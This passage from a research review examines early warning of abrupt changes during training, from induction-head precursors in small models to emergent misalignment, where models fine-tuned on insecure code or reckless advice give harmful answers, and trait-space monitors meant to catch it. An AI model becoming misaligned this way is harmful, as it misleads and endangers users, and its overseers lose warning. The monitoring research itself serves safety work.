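| Training loss falls below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |

Both rules ranked the runs equally well, but the loss rule mostly triggered when the ability was already appearing, and in one case 25 steps afterwards. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a rule gives advance warning. The precursor's lead was about 15% of training. After calibration on 15 runs, it gave forecast intervals about 300 steps wide, which were correct for all 15 remaining runs. A developer who knew only the results for other seeds would have had to allow for a range of 1,750 steps.

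Before training any new models, Howe then published a fixed rule that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule was right in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. It failed in a further experiment, where halving either the learning rate or the batch size lengthened the time between the alarm and induction by a factor of about 2.3, well outside the interval.

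Across 80 runs, however, the alarm had consistently come about 84% of the way to emergence. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, forecasting emergence at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The new rule was right in all five runs of another blind test, at a new learning rate. But a rule that is right only 70% of the time would get all five right about one time in six. The new rule is also much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it forecasts emergence between steps 6,105 and 7,480, a range nearly as wide as the spread between seeds in the first experiment.

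### Runs in which the ability cannot form

Howe measured false alarms by training 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on text without any repetition, so they had nothing to learn it from, and five had only one layer, which is too few. None triggered the alarm.

The language had helped the simple rule. A model could predict the non-repeating text from the current token alone, so attending to the previous token did not improve its predictions there. Howe designed a second language in which the next token also depended on the previous one. This made the previous-token head useful even without induction, and it formed even in runs where induction was blocked. The simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten of those runs, as Howe had predicted before training them.

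The remedy was to also require a slight improvement at copying repeated text at the same time as the first sign. The combined rule raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps in the runs where induction appeared. Across all the experiments, Howe counts no false alarms in 33 blocked runs for the appropriate rule. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and the result from ten runs in the harder language is compatible with a rate of up to 26%.

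In an earlier part of the study, based on 466 grokking runs, one well-tuned combination of measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps with few false alarms, but its lead time collapsed when Howe changed the training method. The change had disrupted the measurements that suppressed false alarms. Another indicator, based on the spectrum of the network's internal activity, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in new runs and turned out to have detected mostly Howe's own changes to training. This indicator differs from Hennick and Corlouer's spectral heat capacity, so its failure does not refute their work, but the spectral heat capacity has not yet passed such a test.

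Howe's forecasts cover one ability in very small models. The previous-token head also formed before induction in seven sets of public checkpoints from models with up to about a billion weights, which suggests that this order is general. Those checkpoints come from only one run per configuration, so they cannot show whether the timing is predictable from one seed to the next.

### Emergent misalignment

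In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A developer fine-tuning a model for a narrow purpose would want a warning before this happens.

It is unclear what to measure. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) divided the overall change in a model's answers into parts. According to the summary in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), alignment made up only about 3% of the change and worsened last, after the shifts in style and persona had peaked. A measure of overall change would therefore rise early, but mostly because of style. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's style, so such a rise could serve as a warning only when compared with harmless runs.

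Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Misalignment appeared in seven combinations of model and seed. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds. At the last checkpoint where a model was not significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart, it had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven cases. Stopping early could therefore avoid most of the harm while keeping most of what the model learned about the coding task.

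How much of the task a model has learned is only a rough guide to when to stop training. Qwen3-235B was last safe at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, when it had learned only 75% of the task. A developer who reused the stopping point from the first run would have stopped the second too late. When fine-tuned on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only about 39% of the task, and none could keep 90% of the task performance while avoiding misalignment. These results were probably worse because bad medical advice is itself close to what the alignment test measures.

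In the code experiments, a fall in truthfulness did not usually give early warning of a fall in alignment. Five combinations of model and seed lost both, and going by the last safe checkpoints that Schreiber and Goldstein report, truthfulness fell first in only one of them.

### Disputed signatures and a monitor without lead time

Other researchers have looked for a sign in the weights. Edward Turner and co-authors reported in 2025 that misalignment appeared along with a sharp turn in the path that an adapter's weights took during training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning changes while the rest stay fixed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this in a 14-billion-weight model trained on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again.

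The model did become misaligned, but the signature was unreliable. The adapter's path turned sharply near step 200 of the first phase, which did not match the change in the model's answers. In later phases the path swung back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the gradient was also an unreliable signal. Even if the turns were reliable, they would give a slightly late warning, because the calculation compares the weights five steps before and five steps after each point.

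Rao and colleagues also tested for hysteresis. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice misaligned the model again. An apparently one-way transition can therefore come from the length of the training answers. The researchers used one model and mainly one data set, so their results do not rule out a signature elsewhere. They also did not test the spectral heat capacity.

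Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured lead time directly in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. For each of seven traits, such as honesty or power-seeking, they compared a model's internal activity under prompts that encourage the trait with its activity under prompts that discourage it. The difference gives a direction for the trait, and every ten steps of fine-tuning they measured how far the model had moved along each direction. They used a statistical model calibrated on other runs to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these measurements, and the alarm went off when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

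On new data sets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms at 5 of 251 safe ones. Training loss missed 47% of the dangerous ones. But among the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the measured change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero. The monitor is therefore a good way to decide when to run a full behavioural test, and it takes little compute, but it rarely gives advance warning.

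All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became misaligned, so scoring each checkpoint separately counted early warnings as mistakes. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) address this problem for failures within a single response, such as getting stuck in a loop. They fix the false-alarm rate, then measure how often the first alarm precedes the failure and compare the result with alarms at random times. The comparison matters because some standard scores ignore timing. A rule that checked only whether a response had reached its maximum length identified looping responses almost perfectly, although it could not warn of a loop in advance.

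Random alarms would be a useful comparison for training runs too, because a long lead is easy to achieve if false alarms aren't counted. In the run that grokked at step 115,000, Xu's alarm came 112,000 steps ahead, while an alarm at a random moment before grokking would have come 57,500 steps ahead on average.

Lead time also depends on how researchers define the change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the measured rate of misalignment varies with the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that a low overall rate can hide a large shift in one kind of behaviour. Suppose the rate rises evenly from 0 to 30% over 60 steps and an alarm goes off at step 12. The lead time is zero if researchers set the threshold for misalignment at 6%, but 28 steps if they set it at 20%.

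### What a single frontier run lacks

A developer training its largest model usually has only one run, while Howe needed 15 to calibrate the first forecast intervals. The developer could do the extra runs on smaller models, but nobody knows whether the alarm would still come 84% of the way through the time to emergence in a much larger model. Some changes may not occur in small models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiments, misalignment appeared consistently only in models with more than 200 billion weights.

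Most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. In the case of induction, researchers had already worked out how it depends on the previous-token head before Howe used that dependence in a forecast. A general indicator such as the spectral heat capacity doesn't require a known mechanism, but researchers must still choose probe examples that reveal the ability.

The third gap is the lack of negative cases. Howe suggests building a library of runs in which an ability cannot form, by removing the data it depends on or restricting the architecture. This is straightforward for the ability to continue repeated text, but for a broad ability such as long-term planning, it is hard to say which data to remove, and removing a lot would change much else about the model. The library would also have to include runs in which the precursor is useful for another purpose, since the simple rule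 failed only in those.

Such monitors are more promising for fine-tuning because the runs are short. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated theirs on 48 runs of 1,000 examples each, including harmless ones, and a developer could do the same with a large model. But the calibration does not transfer reliably. The monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied unchanged to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and it still missed 16% after recalibration. Calibrating it also requires dangerous examples, so a developer may have to deliberately misalign several copies of each new model.
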